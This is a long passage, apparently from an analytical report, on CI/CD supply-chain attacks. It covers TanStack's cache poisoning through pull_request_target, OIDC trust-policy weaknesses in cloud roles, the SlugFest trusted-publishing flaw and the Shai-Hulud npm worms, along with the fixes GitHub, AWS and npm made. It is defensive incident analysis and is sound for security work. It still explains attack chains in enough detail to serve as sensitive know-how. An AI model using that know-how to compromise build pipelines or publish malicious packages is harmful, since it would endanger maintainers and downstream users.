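The attacker first had to use the fork's code to write to the base repository's cache. The read-only permissions did not prevent this because they limit only the repository token, and the cache step writes with a separate token internal to the runner. The job also shared a cache with the main branch because it counted as part of the base repository. Under the ordinary trigger, it would have written to a different part of the cache, which the release workflow does not read. Like Hardy's compiler, the job had two kinds of authority, and its author had restricted only one.

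The restriction was still useful. With a write token, the attacker might have been able to change the repository directly, as happened at elementary-data, without needing the cache.

The second boundary lay between the cache and the release workflow. The workflow requested its files by key, and a key doesn't show who saved an entry, just as a file name at Tymshare didn't show who was allowed to write to the file. The release workflow is a clear example of a confused deputy because it followed the project owners' instructions, and a maintainer had started it by merging good code, but it used its authority on files that an outsider had chosen.

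The third boundary was between the release job and the registry. The attacker's programs crossed it as Trojan horses, using the job's right to publish. Linsley writes in his timeline that the malware requested an identity token through the job's permission, but in his analysis of the causes he writes that it read a token from the memory of the runner's process, with a script copied from the tj-actions attack. If the second version is right, the malware also stole a credential, although it used that credential from the same machine.

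Linsley argues that each of these three flaws was necessary and that none was sufficient. A privileged trigger is fine for adding labels, a poisoned cache can't be used to publish unless it reaches a job with permission to publish, and nobody can take a token from a runner without already running code there. The argument is convincing for the first two flaws but less certain for the third, because Linsley also writes that any code in the workflow can create a token that can publish. If so, the attacker may not have needed to read the runner's memory, and protecting that memory would not have prevented the attack.

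When Linsley wrote, he still wanted to check the logs to confirm that the size workflow had called the cache action. The entry saved at 11:29 is strong evidence that it had. He also did not know whether the attack depended on Nx Cloud, a build service that TanStack used.

### Detection, clean-up and what TanStack changed

TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. At about 19:50, a researcher opened a public issue in the project's repository with a full technical description and a list of 14 of the 42 packages. Linsley says this was about 20 minutes after the publication, but by his timeline it was 24 minutes after the second set and almost half an hour after the first.

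He also thinks the project was lucky because the malicious code broke the tests, which made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

Quick detection did not protect everyone. The public issue had been open for more than 50 minutes when the Nx contributor installed one of the bad versions at 20:43. TanStack's maintainers announced the attack on social media at about 21:00, some three hours before the time given in Nx's account of the incident.

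The bad versions also stayed available after TanStack knew about them. npm does not let owners withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and nearly all the affected packages had dependents. TanStack could only deprecate the bad versions and ask npm's security team to remove them, which took hours. At 21:30, the maintainers identified the size workflow as the way in and deleted the caches of all their repositories.

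Some victims took much longer to clean up. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced many of its workflow tokens after the attack but missed one because it had wrongly concluded that a workflow was unaffected. Attackers used that token to get into its repositories and on 16 May demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

TanStack judged itself more harshly than Fiedler and Larson judge such maintainers. Masiero (2026) reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack wrote it had been too careless, given GitHub's years of warnings. It removed `pull_request_target` from its CI, replaced it with the two-stage design based on `workflow_run`, and switched off its caches. Either removing the trigger or switching off the caches would have stopped this attack. TanStack planned to bring caching back more cautiously and to require an automatic check of workflow files on every pull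 request.

The project's other measures address different attacks. It now pins actions to a fixed commit instead of a movable tag, which defends against another attack like the one on tj-actions. It planned to let only core maintainers change workflow files, but the attacker had not needed to change one. It also stopped using text messages for logins, although this attack did not involve a stolen login.

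TanStack also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only. Many of its members worried that this would discourage newcomers, since maintainers often start by proposing a small change. According to Masiero, TanStack conceded that the measure would not have helped against this attack. It is unclear why, since the attack started with a stranger's pull request.

Linsley complains that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing. He suggests either returning to short-lived npm tokens with a manual review, or checking that a release came from the expected step of the workflow. The workflow check could have caught this attack, since the expected step never ran.

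### What GitHub has changed

Since 8 December 2025, before the attack, `pull_request_target` has always used the workflow file from the repository's default branch, as GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Outsiders can therefore no longer pick an old branch that still contains a vulnerable workflow. This did not help TanStack, whose vulnerable workflow was on the main branch.

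On 18 June 2026, five weeks after the attack, GitHub released version 7 of its checkout action, which most workflows use to fetch code. Unless the owners turn the protection off, version 7 blocks fetching code from a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow, or in a `workflow_run` workflow that follows a pull request. TanStack's size workflow fetched code in the way that version 7 blocks.

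GitHub lists several gaps in the protection. A workflow can still fetch the code with another tool, or fetch hostile code from an unrelated repository. The protection also does not cover workflows started by comments.

GitHub also added the protection to older versions of the action, after postponing the original date of 16 July. Workflows set to use the latest release of a major version, such as version 4, get it automatically, but those pinned to an exact release do not. TanStack's workflow was pinned to release 6.0.2, so even if today's protections had been in place, the project would have had to upgrade first. The usual advice after tj-actions is to pin actions to an exact version, which blocks security fixes as well as malicious changes.

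**Writing to the shared cache.** A change on 26 June deals with the second part of the attack. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that jobs used to get a cache token with write access whatever event triggered them. Now, if people without write access can trigger an event, the jobs it starts can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Repository owners do not have to do anything. If the attack were repeated, TanStack's size workflow would log a warning and continue without saving to the cache, so the release workflow would have nothing malicious to restore.

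This stops a stranger's pull request from reaching the shared cache, and it also covers comments, which the checkout change does not. But jobs started by a push or a timer can still write to the cache. If one of them installs a poisoned dependency, it may be able to leave files there for a release job to pick up.

In September, GitHub added a setting called cache-mode that lets owners limit each workflow or job to the cache access it needs. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) links the setting to the technique behind the recent attacks. A commenter in GitHub's discussion of cache isolation objected that nightly builds commonly have write access and could still poison a release, and recommended that release jobs not use a cache. That recommendation seems right for most projects. A release build takes longer without a cache, but releases are much less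 frequent than test runs.

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) proposed letting organisations ban `pull_request_target` and allow only the ordinary trigger. It released these rules as a preview in June and later made them available to everyone. Administrators can set the rules for all their repositories at once, and GitHub checks them before a workflow starts, so an attacker cannot get around them by editing a workflow file.

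GitHub then made the ban the default. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the block was to start in all public repositories on 2 December 2026, a month later than first planned. GitHub scheduled two-hour trial runs on 9 and 16 November so that owners could find out what would break. Owners who need the trigger can allow it, even for a single workflow file. The block does not apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server.

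A default matters more here than another optional setting. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's measures will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use them, and the response to earlier warnings supports this. TanStack had never audited its workflows for the problem, which GitHub's researchers described in 2021. Even the Python Software Foundation, which published Fiedler and Larson's guide, still had a few repositories to convert in November.

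*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) automatically checked the repositories behind PyPI packages and found dangerous triggers in 7,025 of them and workflows open to cache poisoning in 15,371. These are upper bounds, because the check reads only the workflow files and misses other protections, such as a required reviewer. In 21,166 repositories, some of which may also be in the other two counts, it found workflows that could insert outside text into a command, the flaw at elementary-data. That flaw accounts for 27 of the 49 published security advisories about GitHub actions, compared with eight for dangerous triggers. The new default block covers only one of the triggers through which an outsider can exploit the insertion flaw.

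Datadog Security Labs found that 38 per cent of organisations had at least one workflow with a dangerous trigger or a command injection vulnerability. It also describes an AI-powered campaign called hackerbot-claw, which ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Attackers who can automate the search for vulnerable workflows have little reason to limit themselves to well-known projects.

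On 28 October, GitHub made lockfiles for workflows generally available. A lockfile records the exact version of each action that a workflow uses, so moving a tag no longer changes what the workflow runs. This addresses the weakness exploited in the tj-actions attack and the second stage of the Trivy attack. Lockfiles would not have helped at TanStack, where the attacker did not tamper with any action.

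**The right to publish.** GitHub's changes do much less about the last step, publishing. In its July overview, GitHub (2026) lists staged publishing, in which a person must approve a release before npm makes it available, but projects have to opt in. It also describes a firewall for runners that so far only logs outgoing traffic. The log would help investigators afterwards, but even a firewall that blocked traffic probably wouldn't stop a release job from sending a malicious release to npm, because the job is supposed to contact npm.

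An outsider could therefore no longer repeat the TanStack attack in the same form, because the main branch's cache would reject the write even in a project that had changed nothing. But any code that gets into a release job allowed to request an identity token can still publish through that job, and a poisoned dependency can get there without a pull request.

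## Cloud roles granted to CI jobs

Many CI jobs exchange an identity token for rights in a cloud account, where a mistake can cause a company to lose its production servers. Cloud providers also use the term "confused deputy", but mostly for a different case, in which a vendor or service works in many customers' accounts and one customer gets it to act on another customer's account.

### One vendor, two customers

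*The confused deputy problem*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page, describes an invented vendor, Example Corp, that monitors its customers' cloud spending. To give Example Corp access, a customer creates a role (a set of rights that a program can take on for a limited time) with a trust policy that accepts Example Corp's account. The customer then gives Example Corp the role's name. Whenever Example Corp needs to look at the customer's account, it asks AWS for temporary credentials for that role.

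Suppose Anna and Ben are both customers of Example Corp, and Ben enters the name of Anna's role as if it were his own. The name is not a secret, so he may have seen or guessed it. Example Corp requests the role, and AWS grants it because Anna's policy accepts Example Corp. Ben can now reach Anna's account through Example Corp, which, like Hardy's compiler, used its own authority to act on a name that a customer supplied.

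AWS's remedy is the external ID, a value that the vendor generates for each customer. Example Corp assigns 12345 to Anna and 67890 to Ben, and Anna adds a condition to her trust policy that requests must carry 12345. Example Corp always sends 67890 when it acts for Ben, so if he names Anna's role, AWS refuses the request, and Example Corp doesn't have to work out who owns the role. The vendor must choose the IDs, because if customers could choose their own, Ben could choose 12345.

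AWS services can become confused deputies in the same way. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, can write its logs to a storage bucket in a different account. If the bucket's owner lets CloudTrail write there without further conditions, anyone who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail send it logs from their own account. AWS services therefore identify in their requests the resource, account and organisation they are acting for, and the bucket's owner can require particular values. A company can also set such a condition centrally for all its accounts.

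Both remedies add information about whose request the deputy is carrying out, which was missing from Tymshare's requests to open a file. They work only if the owner of the role or bucket checks that information.

### How a CI job gets a cloud role

CI jobs usually get their roles through identity federation, the exchange of an identity token for temporary cloud credentials. The cloud provider checks GitHub's signature and three main fields of the token, which GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* describes:

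- The issuer is the service that signed the token.
- The audience is the service for which the token is meant.
- The subject is a line of text that names the repository and, depending on the job, a branch, a tag, a pull request event or an environment.

The trust policy controls only who can obtain the role. A separate permissions policy, as AWS explains, controls what the role can do.

By default, GitHub uses the same token issuer for all its customers. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* contrasts this with a private issuer, whose address belongs to one organisation. A private issuer therefore identifies the organisation a token came from, while GitHub's shared issuer shows only that the token came from a job on GitHub, which anyone with an account can run.

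Checking the audience offers little protection because the workflow that requests the token can set it, so access has to be restricted by subject. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* compared more than twenty vendors whose services log in to AWS with OIDC tokens and found that several use one audience value for all customers. The value from one vendor, env0, is a random-looking string that a customer could easily mistake for a private one.

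GitHub lets an enterprise replace the shared issuer address with its own. A cloud account that accepts only that address will reject jobs from outside the enterprise, even if it doesn't check the subject.

### Three trust policies for one role

Larkspur, a fictional bookseller, has forty repositories on GitHub. One of them, `shop`, contains the code for its online shop. A role in Larkspur's AWS account can replace the software on the shop's production servers.

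Suppose first that Larkspur's trust policy checks the issuer and the audience but not the subject. Anyone with a GitHub account who knows the role's name can then obtain the role by running a job in their own repository. This is probably a bad access rule rather than a confused deputy, because *Proof-of-Continuity* formally defines a confused deputy as requiring that the outsider lack the right in question, and Larkspur's rule gives that right to every GitHub user.

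Larkspur could instead accept every subject that begins with `repo:larkspur/`. This would shut out strangers' repositories, but BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that any member with write access to one repository can then write a workflow that obtains the role. At Larkspur, that includes an intern who can edit only the staff handbook, and anyone who steals the intern's token. Strict reviews in `shop` would not help, because the attacker doesn't need access to it. An outsider could also obtain the role by using a privileged workflow in any of the forty repositories as a confused deputy, if that workflow runs strangers' code and has permission to request identity tokens.

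Companies write organisation-wide rules partly because these need no change when someone adds a repository. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) notes that separate role mappings for every job or repository become hard to manage and audit as their number grows.

The strictest of the three policies accepts only `repo:larkspur/shop:environment:production`. In GitHub, an environment is a deployment target with its own protection rules. Larkspur's rules for `production` allow only the main branch and require a second person's approval, so a job can get the role only if it runs in `shop`, names this environment and passes both rules. Robert (2026), in *Megalodon*, prefers this to a policy that names the main branch, because an attacker who pushes to main would pass the branch check without anyone approving the deployment.

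GitHub enforces these rules, though, and AWS receives only the environment's name. If Larkspur never sets up the rules, or an administrator removes them, the subject stays the same and anyone who can write to `shop` can obtain the role. Because the environment's name replaces the branch in the subject, AWS can no longer check the branch there. AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies can now check some of GitHub's other fields. GitHub's guide to AWS still has a note that AWS doesn't support custom fields, so people who follow it may miss the option.

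Even under the strictest policy, an approved job can be a confused deputy, because the reviewer approves the deployment as a whole and has rarely read every dependency that runs during it.

### How common loose policies are

Several groups of researchers discovered in 2023 that companies had left out the subject check. Rijal, Nipper and Emek, of the dating company Tinder, described their search in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*. They expected to find one or two such roles but found several affected organisations within hours. Some of the roles belonged to AWS. One was used to publish container images of AWS's example code, and an older role in the same repository had a label suggesting administrator rights. AWS fixed its roles after the researchers reported them.

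Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) describes a larger test. The researchers collected the names of more than 500 roles in over 275 AWS accounts from public workflow files, then tried to assume each role from their own repository. They succeeded with "a number" of them but did not say how many.

One of the open roles belonged to the British Government Digital Service. The role's source code contained a subject check that restricted access to the main branch of one repository. But the policy had two condition blocks with the same name, and Terraform, the tool that turned the code into a cloud configuration, silently kept only the last and dropped the one with the subject check. Like the seven-day rule at Nx, the check appeared in the file but had no effect. The role could read and change backup copies of the agency's repositories, including private ones. The agency fixed the policy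 in under 26 hours and found no sign that an attacker had exploited the flaw.

Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create roles that accept GitHub's tokens without a subject check, and it now applies similar rules to other shared issuers such as GitLab and Terraform Cloud. Wiz judges that these changes have "mostly eradicated" the problem of such roles for GitHub. However, AWS checks an existing policy only when someone edits it, so a role left unchanged since 2022 could still be open to every GitHub user. Owners can look for misuse of these roles in their AWS logs, which record the repository behind each login.

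AWS would reject the first of Larkspur's policies today but still accept the organisation-wide one. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many companies use an organisation-wide policy, but practitioners have the impression that it is common. BoostSecurity calls it even more common than a rule covering all branches of one repository, and Robert lists it as the mistake he sees most often in audits.

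**Abandoned names.** The best recent figures are for a different weakness, which also affects strict policies. GitHub lets people register a user or organisation name that its previous owner has given up. If Larkspur changed its name on GitHub and forgot the old role, a stranger could register `larkspur`, create a repository called `shop` and add a `production` environment with no rules. A job using that environment would then have exactly the subject that the role's policy requires.

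*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) measured this in the cloud accounts visible to Astrix, a company that sells monitoring for such identities. Of the GitHub names in trust policies, 14 per cent on AWS and 24 per cent on Microsoft's Azure were available for anyone to register. On average, more than twelve cloud identities still trusted a repository under each abandoned name.

An attacker also needs to know which role to request. Skverer searched public workflows and found about 10,000 that log in to a major cloud provider. About 13 per cent of these showed the cloud identity's name in plain text. From this and the roughly 60 names that people abandoned each month, he estimates that eight cloud identities a month became available to any outsider. This figure is a projection rather than a count of takeovers, and it assumes that each abandoned name leads to one usable identity and that the cloud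 account still accepts it.

GitHub has largely closed this route by adding permanent owner and repository IDs to the token's subject for every repository created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A stranger who now registers an abandoned name and creates a repository there gets different IDs, so the old trust policy should reject the token. Skverer's percentages, published in June, therefore no longer show how many names a newcomer could exploit. Someone who took over a name and created the repository before that date may still have a subject in the old format.

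BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub's first version of the repair, in April, which joined each name and number with a hyphen. Names can also contain hyphens, so an outsider could register a name ending in the target's number and wait for the target to adopt the new format. This put even organisations that had never given up their names at risk. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day and later replaced the hyphen with an @ sign, which names cannot contain. BoostSecurity knew of no victims.

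Existing repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in. Owners who opt in have to update their trust policies to match. Microsoft's *Migrate GitHub Actions federated credentials to immutable subjects* (2026) explains how to do this on Azure. A mistake can stop deployments, and according to Robert the error message doesn't make the cause clear. GitLab released a first fix in June. By then, Terraform had only added warnings and was still planning a permanent fix.

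### From a developer's token to cloud administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) documents an attack that went through this link. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated it in 2025. The report does not name the victim and gives most times relative to the first infection.

The attack began with the malicious Nx packages of August 2025, not the poisoned Nx Console release of the following May. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, triggering an update that ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository, and someone first used the token later that day.

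Two days after the infection, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub organisation. The group used a tool that extracts secrets by planting malicious CI workflows, and found the credentials of a service account, an account for use by programs. On the third day, it used this account to obtain temporary AWS credentials through the company's trust relationship with GitHub.

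The credentials were for a role that deployed infrastructure with CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates resources from a template. The role could also create other roles. The attackers submitted a template that did nothing except create a new role with full administrator rights. According to Google, they went from a stolen token to control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours.

They then read stored files, decrypted application keys and shut down production servers and databases. They also renamed all the company's internal repositories and made them public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed their access.

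Google blames "overly permissive trust" in its introduction, but its detailed criticism is that the role had too many permissions, and it does not report that the subject check was missing. A check for the right organisation would probably not have stopped the attackers, who could run workflows inside the company's GitHub organisation. A protected environment might have stopped them if the service account could neither approve its own deployment nor change the environment's rules. Google doesn't mention whether the company used one.

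The evidence for narrower permissions is stronger. Google recommends that a deployment role that only updates existing infrastructure not be allowed to create roles. This restriction would have blocked this route to administrator rights, although the attackers could still have damaged the infrastructure the role could update.

The malware was a Trojan horse, and the attackers then used stolen credentials to move around GitHub. Those credentials were not enough to get into AWS. For that, the attackers needed a CI job, whose identity GitHub would certify and the AWS account would accept. The job was the deputy because it used its cloud access on behalf of attackers who had no such access.

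Other attackers have targeted the same link on a much larger scale. StepSecurity (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 a campaign called Megalodon planted malicious workflows in over 5,500 open-source repositories within six hours. The workflows looked for cloud credentials and identity tokens, among other secrets. Many of these repositories may have had no cloud access to steal.

### What short-lived credentials remove and what they leave

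Before federation, a project typically stored a cloud key among its CI secrets. Anyone who copied the key could use it from anywhere, often for months, until someone noticed and revoked it. With federation, each job gets temporary credentials instead, so there is no stored key to steal between jobs, and any credentials copied from last month's job have expired.

During the job, the temporary credentials are as exposed as a stored key. Robert points out that AWS's standard login step puts them into environment variables by default, where a dependency's install script or a compromised action can read them. They can also outlast the job. Robert says AWS credentials last 15 minutes to an hour, although GitHub's older documentation describes the cloud token as available only while the job runs. If a two-minute job receives credentials that last an hour, a thief who copies them can use them on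 another machine for most of that hour.

Robert had long advised teams simply to switch to identity tokens. After the attacks of May 2026, he added four requirements: a protected environment, a precise subject check, limits on the runner's outgoing traffic, and mandatory review of changes to workflow files. The traffic limits make it harder to send credentials to an attacker, but, as with releases to npm, they don't stop malicious code from misusing the job's access while running inside the job.

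A short lifetime also does not undo what someone did with the credentials. UNC6426's temporary credentials would have expired, but the administrator role the group created with them would not.

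## Package registries and the right to publish

A package registry checks that whoever submits a new version has the right to publish it. It cannot check that the owner intended the release, because an intruder with the owner's credential or access to the owner's release workflow sends the same kind of request. npm also scans new versions for malware, but a scan cannot show whether the owner intended the release. Wrongly accepting a release can have wider effects than a similar mistake in a cloud account, since every project that depends on the package may install the new version.

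### Stored tokens and trusted publishing

Suppose the maintainers of the price library publish with a token that they create on npm's website and save in the repository's secrets. npm can require two-factor authentication (2FA), in which a person confirms an action with a second proof of identity, but nobody is there to do this when a CI job runs. The maintainers therefore let the token bypass 2FA. At each release, the job sends npm the token and the package, and npm looks up which packages the token covers. The request can come from anywhere, so anyone who copies the token can publish from their own machine until the token expires or its owner cancels it.

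With trusted publishing, the owner registers a workflow instead. The entry at npm names a GitHub user or organisation, a repository and the workflow's filename, and can also name an environment. When the workflow runs, the job requests an identity token from GitHub and sends it to npm. npm compares the token with the entry and, if they match, returns a short-lived credential that the job uses to upload the package.

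Trusted publishing prevents an attacker from stealing a publishing token and using it days later from somewhere else, because between releases there is no token to find on a laptop, in the repository's secrets or in an old log. Some package managers still lack this option. Swift's package manager, for example, supports only long-lived credentials for registries. On 30 November, Braden (2026) proposed adding the option in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*.

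After a package owner sets up trusted publishing on npm, an attacker can still steal an old token and publish with it if the token remains valid. npm accepts releases from the registered workflow in addition to token-based and manual releases, and it stops accepting tokens only if the owner chooses a separate setting.

Many package owners have not switched to trusted publishing at all. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined 27 of the most downloaded npm packages in May 2026. The sample is small, and Commit sells package scores. It also infers trusted publishing from provenance, which owners can turn off, so its method can miss packages that use trusted publishing.

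Some of the reluctance to adopt trusted publishing was deliberate. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*, written around the time of npm's token changes in November 2025, did not yet recommend it for high-value packages. The paper cited gaps in 2FA enforcement and small set-up errors, such as a wrong capital letter, that could silently break provenance. Maintainers also had to set up each package by hand. npm has since addressed some of these problems by adding bulk configuration in February 2026 and a 2FA approval step in May.

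Robert objects instead that trusted publishing works only with large CI platforms. Maintainers who publish from elsewhere have to keep using tokens, and everyone else's security depends on a few providers. npm started with GitHub and GitLab and added CircleCI in April 2026.

### SlugFest

npm's entry for a trusted publisher identified the repository by its owner and name. GitHub also gives every owner and repository a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them, according to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. If a project renamed, moved or deleted its repository, anyone could register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package.

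Bloom Security found the flaw and named it SlugFest after the slug, the part of a repository's address that contains the owner and name. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It carried out the whole attack on a package of its own.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent numbers only until the first successful release from the registered repository, so the flaw affected entries that owners had created but never used. For example, an owner might have set up trusted publishing but kept publishing with a token. npm also doesn't check an entry when the owner saves it, so an entry with a misspelt repository name could have been vulnerable too if nobody had registered that name.

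GitHub permanently retires a repository's name if people cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. Nobody else can then register the name. Bloom told Zorz that it had counted only packages whose repository names were still available.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later follow-ups. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. An unused entry now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the entry to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement did not make clear whether entries used to publish before the change got the same protection. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

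Most of the exposed packages probably had few users, but software can install a package without anyone looking at it first. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine.

SlugFest is more like the abandoned names in cloud trust policies than like Hardy's compiler. npm's rule gave the right to publish to whoever held a certain name, and the new holder could use that right directly, without misleading another program.

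### When access to push is access to publish

Even if npm identifies the right repository, it cannot tell whether the people changing the code there are the real maintainers.

On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a package that provides tools for AI agents. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker could already push to the main branch. CloudSEK could not establish how, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine.

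The attacker first changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish with nobody present. The first malicious version failed to install. The second contained GHAPPIER, a loader (a small program that fetches other malware) that eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine. This version was the latest on npm for about 36 minutes.

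The loader ran when someone started the package's program, not when they installed it, so npm 12's block on install scripts would not have stopped it.

CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub, npm or the package itself. The attacker did not need an npm token because the workflow would publish code for anyone who could push it. The attacker pushed the code using stolen access, but the workflow was still a confused deputy because it used its own publishing rights to release code the attacker had chosen.

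Whether trusted publishing makes this worse depends on how the project published before. If it kept a token among its CI secrets, an intruder who could push might have added a workflow to steal the token anyway. But if the owner published by hand with 2FA, trusted publishing lets everyone who can push also publish.

Protecting the main branch may not help, because npm's entry has a field for the workflow's filename but not for its branch. On 1 June 2026, attackers published infected versions of more than 30 packages under Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` name. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a maintainer's account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches. The workflow requested identity tokens, which npm accepted. The attackers never touched the main branch, so its protection rules had no effect. If the entry at npm had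 named a GitHub environment open only to the main branch, GitHub would have rejected those jobs, unless the attackers could also change the environment's rules.

In August, another attacker did not need a maintainer's account. The code generator openapi-react-query-codegen had a workflow that published trial versions when someone commented on a pull request. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* found that any GitHub user could trigger this workflow, which fetched the pull request's code and ran a job that could request identity tokens. When the job installed the dependencies, it could also run a script from the fork.

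The new defaults for install scripts do little to help in such a case. Robert notes that npm 12 blocks dependencies' scripts but still runs the project's own. Here the job had fetched the stranger's fork as if it were the project, so the fork's scripts would still run.

The Hacker News reports that since October, npm has rejected identity tokens from jobs triggered by comments, as it already did for jobs triggered by `pull_request_target`. Attackers can no longer use these triggers to publish directly, but npm would still accept a token from TanStack's release job, because that job started when a maintainer merged a harmless change.

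npm's documentation says that the tokens used in trusted publishing "cannot be extracted or reused". That is too strong, since any program inside the release job can obtain one and publish with it, as the malicious code at TanStack did.

### What provenance proves

The provenance record for the GHAPPIER release is still in the public log of Sigstore, a signing service. A valid record is good evidence that the package came from the workflow, repository and commit it names. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes a package's provenance record as "cryptographic proof of its source and build environment".

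The GHAPPIER release had valid provenance and would have passed npm's signature check. Provenance shows where an artefact was built but not whether its source can be trusted, as CloudSEK points out in a comment quoted by Mascellino.

The record would have helped a reader more in some attacks than in others. In Bloom's test of SlugFest, it named the repository that had taken over the old name. In the Red Hat attack, it named a throwaway branch. A program that checked each record against the project's usual branch and the repository's permanent number could have rejected both records. The GHAPPIER record named the right repository but pointed to the attacker's commit, where a reviewer might have noticed the change to the workflow.

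TanStack is the hardest case because its records pointed to ordinary merges by maintainers, while the malicious code came from the cache. Reading every line of the source named in those records would not have revealed the problem.

Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* says that TanStack "did everything right on paper", since it had 2FA on all maintainers' accounts, trusted publishing and provenance for every release. This is a fair description of how TanStack handled publishing, but it is generous to the project as a whole, which had a workflow that ran strangers' code.

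Some developers would rather have authors sign their packages. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises a discussion in which one commenter complained that Linux distributions have had such signatures since the 1990s, while npm has rejected even optional signing for a decade. Another replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too.

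That reply is right if the signing key is on the build machine, but a hijacked workflow cannot use a key that stays with a person. That person would have to inspect the finished package before signing it. At TanStack, an author who checked only the source would have signed the malicious version.

### How Shai-Hulud worms spread

The Shai-Hulud worms use a maintainer's right to publish to infect more packages. When someone installs an infected package, its install script runs with the rights of that person or of a CI job. The script searches for credentials in places such as those described above for workstations. It then looks up which packages the victim can publish, adds the malware to them and publishes new versions. When other people install those versions, the cycle repeats. Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm* reports that the August worm in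 openapi-react-query-codegen tried to spread to every package the victim maintained.

A maintainer with fifty packages is therefore a much better target than a maintainer with one, even if that one is more popular. This helps explain why one theft can affect hundreds of packages within hours.

Published counts of the waves measure different things. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives separate counts of packages and versions for the first wave, two numbers that others often confuse. Underhill's *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported on the August wave the day it appeared. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) is the source for the October wave.

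| Start of the wave | Known way in | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Dozens of maintainers' accounts | 195 packages, over 500 malicious versions | SecurityWeek |
| 29 April 2026 | Not given | 4 SAP packages | Endor Labs |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack's release workflow | More than 160 packages | Endor Labs |
| 1 June 2026 | A maintainer's account at Red Hat | More than 30 packages | BoostSecurity |
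| 4 August 2026 | A GitHub account | Hundreds of packages | Underhill |
| October 2026 | Write access to Tensorlake's repository | 1 package, 1 version | The Hacker News |

Endor Labs counted the May attack as the fifth wave in eight months, so there were apparently two more between September and late April. GitGuardian later put the August figure at more than 800 packages. None of these numbers measures how many people installed an infected version. The waves may have different authors, since TeamPCP released the worm's source code in May.

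Attackers have shifted from targeting npm accounts towards targeting GitHub. This is expected as package owners adopt trusted publishing, because a laptop with no npm token often still has a GitHub token. An attacker who can push to a repository can try to publish through its workflow.

That happened to Tensorlake, which offers cloud services for AI applications. According to The Hacker News, malicious files reached the main branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. The repository's own release workflow published them in version 0.5.144 a day later. A maintainer could have prevented the release by noticing the commit before then.

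The worm in that version used an install script. It could create provenance for the versions it republished, so packages it infected later might also look properly signed. It also left a program on the machine that kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner revoked the token, the program would run more of the attacker's code, probably to destroy data. It is therefore safer to disconnect the machine before revoking the token, although revocation is normally the first step.

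Attackers also approach maintainers directly. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a Node.js maintainer, describes a contact who pressed the author to install "review software" from a direct download link. The blog names five other well-known JavaScript maintainers whom the same campaign targeted.

### What npm and PyPI have changed

GitHub, which owns npm, has tightened the rules repeatedly since the first worm, but package owners still have to turn on several of the strongest protections themselves.

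| Protection at npm | Does it apply automatically? |
|---|---|
| End of the old "classic" tokens | Yes, since December 2025 |
| 90-day limit on tokens that can publish | Yes |
| 2FA for publishing | By default for new packages only |
| Expiry of unused trusted-publishing entries | Yes, since October 2026 |
| Block on dependencies' install scripts | Yes, for people who use npm 12 |
| Trusted publishing | No |
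| Refusal of all publishing tokens | No |
| Human approval of each release | No |

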